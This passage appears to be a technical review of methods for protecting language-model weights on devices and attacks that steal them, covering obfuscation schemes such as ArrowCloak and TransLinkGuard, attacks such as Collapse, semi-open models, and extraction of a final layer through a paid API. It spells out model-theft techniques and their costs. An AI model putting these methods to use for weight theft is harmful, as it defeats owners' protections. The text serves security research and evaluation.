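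Adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the relations well. But with a random matrix $R$ added to the weights $W$ and an input $X$, the card returns $XW + XR$, and the TEE has to calculate $XR$ to remove it. That takes as much work as calculating $XW$. Designers therefore choose masks with a simple structure, which take less work to remove.

### ArrowMatch: the direction of a column survives

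Reordering moves a column and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction, meaning the proportions between its entries. ArrowMatch, an attack by Wang and colleagues, relies on this. It also relies on the owner having fine-tuned a public model, because fine-tuning changes each column's direction only slightly.

Suppose a public column is (1, 0). The owner's training changes it to (1, 0.1), and the disguise multiplies it by 3, giving (3, 0.3). The cosine of the angle between the disguised column and the public one is

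$$\frac{3\times1+0.3\times0}{\sqrt{3^2+0.3^2}\times1}=0.995,$$

where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Against another public column, (0, 1), the cosine is only about 0.1. The attacker concludes that the disguised column came from (1, 0) and puts it back in that position.

The attacker then shrinks the column to the length of its public counterpart, which gives about (0.995, 0.0995). The true column is (1, 0.1), so the copy is half a percent too short but points in exactly the right direction. The public model supplies only the column's position and approximate length. The disguised column contains the 0.1 that came from the owner's private training.

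Real columns are much easier to tell apart than columns of two numbers. Wang and colleagues measured cosine distance (one minus the cosine) across three models and four data sets. On average, a private column was 0.0006 from its public original, an angle of about 2 degrees. The second-closest public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees.

They attacked five schemes:

- SOTER and ShadowNet, which Zhang and colleagues had already defeated.
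- TransLinkGuard, which reorders the columns.
- Tempo, which reorders and scales them.
- TSQP, which first trains the weights to look unlike the public ones and then scales them.

The attacked models were BERT-Base, GPT2-Base, GPT2-XL (the largest, at 1.5 billion weights) and the image classifier ViT-Base. The attacker had labels for less than 1% of the training data and used them to correct the column lengths.

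On average, the attacker's copy was 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times when nothing was protected. The attack therefore closed about 96% of the gap between the black-box baseline and no protection. It matched more than 98% of the columns to their correct positions.

Several of these schemes had been tested against a thief who starts training from the disguised weights as they are. This attack is weak because the shuffled columns are a worse starting point than the public model, which the thief also has.

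### ArrowCloak and its hardness argument

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that does change directions. The owner mixes the private columns in random proportions to make one hidden vector $v$. Each column $w_i$ then becomes

$$p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

with secret numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the owner shuffles the results. To undo this, the TEE multiplies the input by $v$ once and subtracts the right multiple from each output. ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than against a fully shielded model.

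Wang and colleagues also argue that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors (LWE), a problem that underlies some modern encryption. Solving LWE means solving a system of linear equations with a small random error added to each, where all arithmetic is done modulo a large number. The researchers express the public weights as the disguised weights times an unknown matrix, plus the changes made by fine-tuning, which serve as the errors.

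This argument shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, but a security proof has to show the reverse, that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could solve LWE. The unknown matrix is also far from random, because the owner builds all 589,824 of its entries from about 3,000 secret numbers.

The check on the size of the errors is weak too. For 768 columns, LWE requires errors with a standard deviation above about 55. Weights are small decimals, so Wang and colleagues first multiply them by a power of two to turn them into integers. A large enough power would raise the standard deviation of any set of errors above 55.

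### Collapse: four disguises reduced to one form

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* described an attack called Collapse that defeats ArrowCloak. The paper shows that seven published schemes are all built from four operations, and that six of the seven use only one of them:

- a sparse mask $S$, which alters a few individual weights
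- a low-rank mask $L$, which adds multiples of a few hidden vectors to every column
- scaling, $D$
- reordering, $\Pi$

However a designer combines them, the result can be rewritten as

$$(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

So an attack on this form applies to every combination. The form also includes schemes that hide a small number of weights, such as NNSplitter and Magnitude, because both are sparse masks.

A low-rank mask changes the weights along only a few directions. For example, if each column has three entries and the hidden vector is (0, 0, 1), adding any multiple of that vector changes the third entry and leaves the first two unchanged. In BERT-Base, a column has 768 entries, and the test used masks with two hidden vectors, so 766 of the 768 independent directions are unchanged.

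The attacker doesn't know which directions those are, but the owner helps by changing the keys. Designers refresh the keys regularly so that a thief can't accumulate evidence about any one of them. Each refresh gives the attacker another view of the same private weights under a different mask. Collapse uses at least four views, in three stages:

1. Line up the columns across the views. If 32 columns from one view and 32 from another come from the same originals, they contain only 36 independent directions between them. If one column differs, they contain 37.
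2. Compare the lined-up views to find the directions that the low-rank masks occupy, and remove the masks.
3. Match the columns to the public model, as in ArrowMatch. Replace the entries that look altered with public values, then fine-tune on at most 1% of the training data.

The Collapse paper checked each stage against the true answer, using BERT-Base trained on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are averages of three runs.

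| Stage | What the attacker recovers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching columns across views | 100.00% correct |
| 2 | The low-rank mask | 99.97% similar to the true mask |
| 3 | The original order of the columns | 100.00% correct |
| 3 | The positions of individually altered weights | 99.22% found |

The next table gives accuracy averaged over ten combinations of model and task. The largest model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.54 billion weights.

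| Scheme | Disguise | Training from the disguised weights | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | sparse mask | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | low-rank mask | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | scaling | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | reordering | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling and reordering | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations | combined | 39.7% | 90.0% |

The white-box baseline was 91.1% and the black-box baseline was 62.5%. Collapse therefore closed 96–98% of the gap, and the figure was lowest when all four operations were combined.

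The third column shows how a weak test can mislead a designer. A thief who trains from the disguised weights ends up more than 20 points below one who ignores them. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, found a statistical weakness in earlier disguises and proposed a low-rank mask to fix it. It reported that the mask limited the thief to 0.94 times a reference accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier methods. If the reference is the black-box baseline, as is usual in these studies, the thief in that test would have done better by ignoring the stolen weights.

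The black-box baseline in the Collapse tests looks weak as well. BERT-Base reached only 58% on a two-way sentiment test after training on several hundred labelled sentences. A better baseline would make the stolen weights less of an advantage, but the recovered copies would still be almost as good as the originals.

Collapse assumes that the attacker can identify the public model and record the weights through several key changes. If the owner never changed the keys, the attacker would have only one view of the weights. The paper acknowledges that frequent key changes can make the weights easier to recover, but it doesn't report how well ArrowCloak would protect them against an attacker with a single view.

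### A new disguise with a limited claim

The paper adds two operations of its own. One makes each exposed column a mixture of two private columns, and the other mixes the rows as well. Against this extended disguise, Collapse averaged 62.2%, about the same as the black-box baseline.

The test used the existing version of Collapse, which was not adapted to the new mixing. The paper describes its result as empirical and specific to that attack, and doesn't claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

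The individual scores support that caution. On ViT-Base, the attacker reached 53.4%, which is 15 points below the black-box baseline, so the attack was clearly weak. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same attack beat the baseline by 16 points on the sentiment test and 9 points on a question-answering test. Under Min and colleagues' three-point tolerance, the disguise fails in two of the nine cases, even though no one has yet tried to adapt the attack.

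### Reused masks give away the key

ArrowMatch and the last stage of Collapse need a public model. Saini and colleagues found an attack that works without one, because it targets the masks on the features instead of the weights.

TransLinkGuard has to shuffle some features inside the TEE so that they match the shuffled weights. An attacker who could see the features before and after shuffling could easily work out the secret order, so the TEE first adds a random mask. To save time, it can mix about ten stored masks instead of drawing a new one.

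For example, suppose the TEE stores one mask, (1, 2, 0), and multiplies it by a new secret number $\alpha$ at each use. The features $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ leave the TEE as $(x_1+\alpha,\ x_2+2\alpha,\ x_3)$. The third feature is unprotected. An attacker can also double the first number and subtract the second to get $2x_1-x_2$, whatever $\alpha$ was. So one stored mask hides one direction out of three, however often the TEE changes $\alpha$.

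In Llama-3 8B, the masked features have 14,336 entries, and ten stored masks hide only ten directions. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so they can feed in chosen inputs, filter out the ten directions and see where each entry ends up. They can then recover the secret order and the exact weights.

| Model | Time to recover one layer's secret order |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 6.2 minutes |
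| Gemma 3 27B | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama-3 70B | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 100.7 minutes |

At these rates, the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. The test program used a single thread, so an attacker who ran the calculation in parallel would need less time. The rebuilt 8B model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

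Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard with stored masks, so the timings don't apply to a version that draws a new mask each time. Storing more masks only lengthened the attack, and using a random subset each time didn't stop it. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory could hold at most about 56 masks per layer for the 8B model. The same flaw lets an attacker recognise the hidden test inputs that SOTER and TSQP use to check the graphics card's computations.

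### Defining what a released model should hide

These designers tested their disguises against the attacks they could think of. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argue that they should first define security, as cryptographers do, by setting out games that no efficient attacker can win with more than a negligible advantage. They define three:

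- **Weight recovery.** The attacker receives the released weights and wins by producing a close copy of the originals.
- **Efficient inference.** The released version is deliberately slow. The attacker wins by getting the same answers with less computation.
- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker receives two original models trained on the same data and the released version of one of them, and wins by telling which one it came from.

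Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in either of the last two games is also secure in the first. A successful weight-recovery attack therefore breaks all three, although for efficient inference the proof holds only if recovery plus one normal run takes less computation than one slow run.

They then break TaylorMLP, which uses no TEE. It replaces the weights in some layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates each layer's calculation. The released model runs up to eight times slower, and TaylorMLP's designers claimed that fine-tuning it was infeasible.

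Each coefficient is the secret weight times a number that depends on another secret, $u$. In simplified form, the first two are

$$\Theta_1 = w f'(u), \qquad \Theta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w f''(u),$$

where $w$ is the weight and $f$ is the layer's publicly known activation function. Dividing one by the other cancels $w$ and leaves an equation in $u$ alone.

For example, if $f(u)=u^3$, which is simpler than the functions real models use, with $w = 5$ and $u = 2$, the released coefficients are 60 and 30. For this function, their ratio equals $u$, so $u = 60/30 = 2$ and $w = 60/(3\times2^2) = 5$.

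On six models of up to 13 billion weights, Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1%. Recovering the largest model's weights took under ten minutes on a desktop processor, and they estimate the cost at 22 cents. Recovery takes longer than a single short answer from the slow model, so the efficient-inference proof doesn't strictly apply, but this matters little in practice because a thief needs to recover the weights only once.

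The definitions help expose bad schemes, but none describes the protection an owner needs. Yang and colleagues say the first is too weak because a thief can profit without recovering the exact weights. For example, the thief could repair a stolen copy by fine-tuning it.

The third is too strict. A correct release gives the same answers as its original, so an attacker could run all three models on a few inputs and see which original agrees with the release. Unless the two originals behave identically, every scheme that lets people use the model fails this game.

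### What would match encryption

Full memory encryption gives the attacker nothing of value except the device's answers. Disguising the weights is as secure only if the attacker gains nothing more from the data the graphics card receives or computes, including the disguised weights, masked features and results, across every key change and for any inputs the attacker chooses. A proof must show either that an attacker could produce equally convincing data without the private model, or that extracting anything from the data would solve a problem already believed to be hard. Yang and colleagues also want designers to attack their own schemes, because a proof covers only the threats included in its model.

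Using a new dense random mask every time comes close to this standard, but it puts back into the TEE the work that the owner wanted to move out. Saini and colleagues' protected Llama-3 8B ran 37 to 55 times slower when it generated new masks for features alone than when it used stored ones. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off between security and speed and propose another design to avoid it.

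Even the insecure disguises save less time than expected from the amount of arithmetic they move to the graphics card. In the Collapse paper's prototype, one block of BERT-Base protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, but the graphics card's calculations took only about 6 of those. Nearly all the rest was spent moving data and undoing the disguise, partly because the prototype was written in Python. Wang, Dong and colleagues' own version of ArrowCloak was 2.83 times faster than running the whole model in the TEE, which is a modest gain given that it loses the TEE's protection of the weights.

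## Large language models with missing layers or weights

In the tests on image classifiers, attackers had more compute than they needed and too little data. A thief repairing a large language model is instead short of compute, although a rival company or a government may have a great deal of it. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), so they can train on text without labels, and anyone can download more text than they have the compute to train on.

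A score after a fixed number of examples therefore tells the owner of a language model very little. A fairer measure is how much training the plaintext remainder saves. Let $C_{\text{sub}}(S)$ be the compute an attacker needs to match the original when the weights in $S$ are secret, and $C_{\text{BB}}$ the compute needed without any of the weights. Then

$$\text{training saved}=1-\frac{C_{\text{sub}}(S)}{C_{\text{BB}}}.$$

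If matching a model takes ten million GPU-hours without its weights and 100,000 with the unencrypted half, that half saves 99% of the training. If all the weights are encrypted, the saving is zero. An attacker without stolen weights can start from a public model, so $C_{\text{BB}}$ is small when the owner's model is no better than the public ones. The measure matters most for a model that is much better than they are.

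None of the studies that hide parts of a language model reports this figure. They give the attacker a small, fixed amount of training and compare scores.

### Semi-open models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, ask which layers a vendor should hide from a customer, such as a hospital, that has to run the model on its own premises. In this arrangement, called a semi-open model, the customer can read most of the layers and fine-tune them on private records, while secure hardware holds the rest.

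A language model passes each token through a stack of similar layers, 32 of them in Llama2-7B and 80 in Llama2-70B. Each layer adds its output to a vector of numbers that represents the token. SOLID, the scheme that Huang and colleagues propose, hides the first one or two layers. DarkneTZ, a scheme adapted from image classifiers, hides the last layer.

The attacker fills the missing layers with random numbers and trains this copy on 51,000 samples from two public collections, using the protected model's answers as labels. The table gives the copy's score as a percentage of the protected model's, averaged over sixteen tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, code and mathematics.

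| Model | Share hidden by SOLID | First layers hidden (SOLID) | Everything hidden | Last layer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.50% | 21.9% | 22.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 3.16% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.16% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Phi-2 | 6.25% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 88.9% |

(The text of the paper gives SOLID's share for Llama2-70B as 1.25%, but two layers out of 80 is 2.5%.)

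Hiding the last layer fails to protect the model. With 51,000 samples, the attacker's copy of Llama2-7B reached 86.5% of the original's score, and with 500,000 it reached 96.9%. Factual recall was the hardest ability to restore. On Llama2-70B, the copy reached 96.7% of the original's score on a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 40.1% on questions it had to answer from memory. The exam result may overstate the attack's success, because the attacker's training data included material from the same exam collection.

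Hiding the first layers limited recovery in every test. Giving attackers ten times as much data raised the Llama2-7B copy's score only from 25.3% to 25.8%. When Huang and colleagues moved the single hidden layer through Llama2-7B, the copy's score stayed near 20% at every position up to about the fourteenth layer, and attackers recovered more when the hidden layer came later. In Phi-2, where they hid two layers at a time, only hiding the first pair limited recovery.

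They also hid a growing part of Llama2-7B, starting with one small matrix in the first layer. The copy reached about 85% when only that matrix was hidden and 22% when the whole layer was. Hiding more layers added little protection and made the model harder for the customer to adapt. Accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics fell from 29% to 21% as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five.

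### A baseline at the level of guessing

A score of 22% in this test means the copy doesn't work at all, because a copy can score points by guessing. On a test with two possible answers to each question, guessing gets 50%, so if the original scores 80%, a copy that guesses gets 62.5% of the original's score. On one such test, the copies of Llama2-70B got 62.6% of the original's score with the first layers hidden and 63.0% with everything hidden. On code and mathematics, where guessing doesn't help, both scored almost zero.

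Huang and colleagues take the match between the two as evidence that SOLID protects as well as full encryption. But their attacker facing full encryption starts with 70 billion random weights and has 51,000 training samples, which is too few to train a language model from scratch. A sensible attacker without stolen weights would download a public model, which would score far above guessing on most of these tests before any further training.

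An attacker with 97.5% of Llama2-70B's weights ended up with a worse model than one available as a free download. The attack was probably poor, as with the SEAL attacks that did worse than attacks without any weights. The first layers may also be hard to replace, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The paper includes a theorem meant to explain why early layers matter more. It applies to a language model idealized as an infinite stack of attention layers, with one layer hidden and replaced by random values. Under the theorem, if that layer comes early enough, every token almost surely ends up with the same list of numbers, so the copy can't tell words apart.

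The trouble is that the correct weights produce the same collapse. In this simplified model, each layer turns its input $X$ into $(I+A)X$, where $I$ leaves $X$ unchanged and $A$ contains the attention shares, with each row adding up to 1. Take two tokens with the values 3 and 1, each giving 75% of its attention to itself and 25% to the other. After one layer the values are

$$3+(0.75\times3+0.25\times1)=5.5,\qquad 1+(0.25\times3+0.75\times1)=2.5.$$

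The sum has doubled from 4 to 8, but the difference has grown only from 2 to 3. After 20 such layers, the difference is less than 0.2% of the sum. The difference shrinks relative to the sum for all but special inputs, such as two values that add up to exactly zero. This happens even though no layer is missing, and the theorem leaves out the feed-forward blocks in real language models, which process each token separately. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the attacker failed.

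The rule for deciding how many layers to hide has a related weakness, because the vendor measures the loss of the locked copy without running the attack. The vendor fills the first layers with random numbers, measures the loss on 1,500 samples, and hides one more layer at a time until the loss is within 5% of a completely random model's. Huang and colleagues justify this by arguing that fine-tuning hardly moves the weights when the data set is tiny compared with the model.

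In the original experiments, the shortcut worked for four models. Their loss before training closely predicted the copy's average score, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. The shortcut failed on OPT-350M, a much smaller model, where hiding the middle layers gave the best protection. Its underlying assumption also fails for models of any size when the thief has a large training budget.

### Solving for one hidden layer

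A hidden layer's weights are much easier to recover for an attacker who can see the layer's inputs and outputs than for one who sees only the model's final answers. The simplest example is the last step of a language model, which multiplies the hidden state (the list of numbers passed from layer to layer) by a matrix $W$ to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then turns the logits into probabilities.

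Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state has two numbers, and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (2, 0, 1), which are the first column of $W$. The state (0, 1) gives the second column, so an attacker who knows the states can recover the whole matrix from two inputs. Real hidden states aren't this simple, but the attacker can still solve for $W$ with ordinary least squares. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, this takes a little over 4,096 tokens of varied text, or several pages.

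In a semi-open model with only this final matrix hidden, the attacker can compute the states by running the readable layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), who extracted a private final layer on top of a public model in much this way.

A complete hidden layer contains attention and a feed-forward block, so one round of least squares won't recover it. The attacker can instead train a replacement for that layer alone to reproduce the recorded outputs, which takes far less computation than training the whole model.

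Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who could choose the input text and see the output of the hidden layers. Even with this access, the attacker's copy of Llama2-70B reached only 22.4% of the original's score when SOLID protected the model.

That result is surprising given how much information the attacker had. Two layers of Llama2-70B contain about 1.75 billion weights, and each token reveals 8,192 output numbers. If the 51,000 samples averaged 100 tokens, the attacker recorded about 42 billion numbers, or 24 for every unknown weight. Many of these numbers are partly redundant because similar words produce similar outputs, but the attacker can collect more by making more queries. The outputs probably contain enough information to determine a close imitation of the layers, even though training didn't produce one. Training for longer, or starting from something better than random numbers,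 might.

A vendor can reduce this risk by masking the traffic, as TEESlice does. Without masking, a few hidden layers at the bottom of the stack are protected only as long as nobody finds a better way to train two layers from their inputs and outputs.

### What queries alone gave away

Carlini and colleagues went further and extracted the final matrix using only a paid API, without access to any hidden states or other weights.

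The method relies on the shape of the matrix. In the small example, the state (1, 1) gives the logits (3, 3, 2), the sum of the other two answers. Each answer has three numbers but is a combination of the matrix's two columns. Someone who collects many answers and finds only two independent directions among them knows that the hidden state has two numbers.

For a real model, the attacker stacks the logits for thousands of random prompts into a table $Q$. Since $Q=WH$, where $H$ contains the unknown hidden states, $Q$ has only as many independent directions as a hidden state has entries. In an SVD of $Q$, the singular values drop sharply at that number. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden state has 2,048 entries, the drop came at 2,047.

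The same SVD also yields the final matrix, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. SEAL's hidden weights had the same ambiguity. An attacker who has the readable layers of a partly encrypted model avoids this ambiguity because they can compute $H$.

Commercial services didn't return complete logits. They did return log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and let users add a bias to the logit of any chosen token. A large bias $B$ pushes an unlikely token $i$ into the top five, next to a reference token $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that the service returns, the difference between the original logits is

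$$z_R-z_i=y_R-y_i+B.$$

(The bias has the opposite sign in the paper.) If the logits are 5 and 1 and the bias is 100, the service's figures differ by −96, and adding 100 gives the true difference of 4. The attacker repeats this four tokens at a time until the list is complete.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on models that the company offered in January 2024.

| Model | Cost of finding the size of the hidden state | Cost of the final matrix |
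|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the sizes. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones after the researchers corrected for the unknown mixing. They chose not to extract the matrices of the two larger models.

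After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. The defences Carlini and colleagues suggest include removing the bias option, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Refusing those requests makes the attack about ten times more expensive. Hiding log-probabilities entirely isn't enough, because an attacker can raise and lower biases until the model's top choice changes and work out the logits from that. The best version of this method needs about 3.7 queries per logit.

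The attack recovers only the final layer, and the researchers see no obvious way to extend it to the next. In a model like LLaMA 65B, with a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final matrix has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attack doesn't threaten most of a fully encrypted model. But if an owner keeps only the final matrix secret and the service exposes enough about its logits, a thief can defeat all of the protection without touching the hardware.

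### SecNeuron: encrypting neurons by task

Vendors may also want to lock particular abilities while leaving the rest of the model usable. *SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a hospital could download an encrypted model and receive keys that let it ask medical questions but not write code.

The scheme encrypts neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron here is a set of input weights and output weights that together respond to some pattern in the text. To find the neurons for a task, the developer measures the average activation $I(t,n)$ of each neuron $n$ on text from task $t$, and subtracts a penalty if the neuron is also active on another task:

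$$S(t,n)=I(t,n)-\lambda\max_{t'\ne t}I(t',n).$$

With a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, a neuron that scores 10 on code and 2 on stories gets 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 for code. One that scores 10 on both gets 5. The developer picks the highest-scoring neurons until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total. About 15% of the neurons were enough for each task.

Neurons that belong to several tasks are available to anyone licensed for any of them, and neurons that belong to no task are available to every licensed user. Without a licence, no neurons are available and the model's accuracy is 0%. The device deletes the neurons it can't decrypt, so the model doesn't run on random numbers in their place.

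Wang and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. They claim that accuracy on unauthorised tasks falls below 25%, but several of their results are higher.

| Model | Locked tasks | Task measured | Fully unlocked | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | health | health | 47.2% | 25.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | email and code | code | 71.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | health, email and code | code | 82.0% | 36.7% |
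| Gemma-2-27B | health and code | code | 82.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | health and mathematics | mathematics | 86.4% | 47.0% |

Unlocking email raised code accuracy on Gemma-2-27B from 36.7% to 50.8%, presumably because email and code share neurons. Next-token accuracy overstates how much coding ability a locked model retains, because a model can guess brackets and common words in a program without being able to write one. In one example in the paper, the locked Gemma fails to produce meaningful code but can still do mathematics.

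Wang and colleagues did not test a retraining attack. They argue that restoring a locked ability would require searching through $2^{128}$ possible keys, but this is true only of recovering the original weights. A licensed user can restore the ability without them by putting new neurons in the gaps and training on public code.

With one task locked, the device deletes about 12% of the feed-forward neurons, so the user keeps most of the network, including its general language ability. The security proof rules out decryption by users who pool their keys, but it doesn't cover further training of the remaining network. A determined user with a few graphics cards could probably regain a good part of the locked ability that way, though nobody seems to have tried, so it isn't known how much.

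The encryption may also be weak, because in the paper's pseudocode the counter for each neuron starts at the neuron's number. Neuron 7 would use counters 7, 8, 9 and so on for successive 16-byte blocks, and neuron 8 would start at 8. If both neurons use the same key, neuron 8's first block is encrypted with the same random bits as neuron 7's second, and an attacker can cancel those bits by combining the two ciphertexts. Giving each neuron a different nonce (a number used along with the counter) would prevent this, and the actual program may do so.

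### What pruned models retain

A pruned language model resembles a stolen copy with some of its weights missing. Pruning experiments weren't designed to study security, but some used much more training than the attacks did, so those are better evidence of how much performance retraining can restore.

Gromov and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from open language models and used a little fine-tuning to repair the damage. Accuracy on question-answering tests barely fell until they had removed a large share of the layers, up to half in some models. Most of the layers they could remove without much loss were among the deeper ones.

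Encrypting only the deeper layers may therefore hide nothing a thief needs, because the thief can delete those layers. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that hiding the last layer fails.

It also raises a doubt about their results for later layers. A randomly filled layer adds noise to the running list of numbers that every later layer uses, whereas skipping the layer passes that list on unchanged. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* reports experiments from 2026 in which only a few groups of layers broke a model when removed on their own. An attacker who is missing, say, the tenth layer of Llama2-7B might therefore do much better by skipping it than by filling it with random numbers, which left Huang and colleagues' attacker close to guessing. The very first layer, which SOLID hides, is harder to do without.

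In *Sheared LLaMA* (2023), Xia and colleagues removed more of the model, cutting Llama2-7B down to 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion weights, and then trained the results on about 50 billion tokens. The small models beat open models of similar size, using about 3% of the compute needed to train such models from scratch. By the measure at the start of this section, the remaining 20–40% of the weights saved about 97% of the training compute.

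But that figure is for matching a small model, and a thief wants the original's full ability. In the *Minitron* work (2024), NVIDIA researchers likewise derived models with 8 billion and 4 billion weights from one with 15 billion, using up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. They trained the pruned models to imitate the original's outputs, which a thief with a working device could also do, at least in part.

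As with SEAL, pruning is an imperfect comparison for theft because a pruner keeps the most useful weights, while an owner who encrypts selectively tries to hide them. Pruning results are therefore close to a best case for the thief, and an owner who chooses well which weights to encrypt should get more protection than these results suggest.

How well hiding part of a model protects it depends on how much damage the missing part causes and how hard it is to recover. Removing a super weight can cripple a model, but a thief could find a replacement by trial and error. Removing a layer that stores thousands of facts may do less damage, but the layer may take far more text to relearn. Owners have measured the damage, because that takes minutes, but have mostly guessed at how hard the missing parts are to relearn.

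### What a repair would cost

Training can repair a stolen copy with inexact weights as well as one with missing weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a billion tokens of further training were enough to repair a small language model with inexact weights.

A billion tokens is very little next to the original training of a large one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Each token costs about the same compute in a repair as in the original training if the attacker trains the whole network, so the share is

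$$\frac{1\times10^{9}}{15.6\times10^{12}}\approx0.0064\%.$$

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For 405 billion weights and a billion tokens, that is about $2.4\times10^{21}$ operations. The last column of the table assumes 100 graphics cards, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second.

| Tokens in the repair | Share of the original training | Time on 100 cards |
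|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.006% | 17 hours |
| 10 billion | 0.06% | 7 days |
| 100 billion | 0.6% | 70 days |
| 1 trillion | 6.4% | about 2 years |

The thief would need many cards anyway, because the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and training needs several times as much memory. A company with thousands of cards would have enough computing power for any row of the table, while a small group would have enough for the first or second.

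These results don't show that a billion tokens is enough. Brown and colleagues repaired a model with 1.5 billion weights, starting from a copy that had a rough value for every weight. A thief has no values for the encrypted weights unless a related public model supplies them. The thief has to teach the model again whatever was stored only in those weights, and rare facts may turn up only a few times in a trillion tokens. *Sheared LLaMA* needed 50 billion tokens for models of at most 2.7 billion weights. Partial encryption would be a real obstacle if repairing a 405-billion-weight model with a quarter of its weights missing took several trillion tokens, but it would delay a well-funded thief by only a week if the repair took ten billion.

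### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have encrypted increasing shares of a large language model's individual weights and, for each share, retrained the incomplete copy with a substantial training budget. Huang and colleagues came closest by attacking Llama2-7B and Phi-2 with more and more of the early layers hidden. But they hid whole layers and filled them with random numbers, and their largest attack set had 500,000 samples, which is only about 100 million tokens if the samples averaged 200 tokens each.

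Two other tests on language models leave the same gap. Refael and colleagues used only LoRA adapters to retrain Phi-2, and the Collapse attack in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* started from a public model.

The missing experiment could be run on an open model with a few billion weights. A researcher could hide 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90% of the weights under each selection rule, and train each copy on one, ten and a hundred billion tokens. The attacker should be allowed to fill the gaps with random values, zeros or weights from a related public model, and the black-box attacker should start from the best public model of a different family. Plotting the loss against the number of training tokens would show how much training the attacker saves when each share of the weights is readable. The experiment would need several model sizes to show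 whether the saving grows or shrinks with scale, because the owners with most to lose have models hundreds of times larger than any that a security researcher has retrained.
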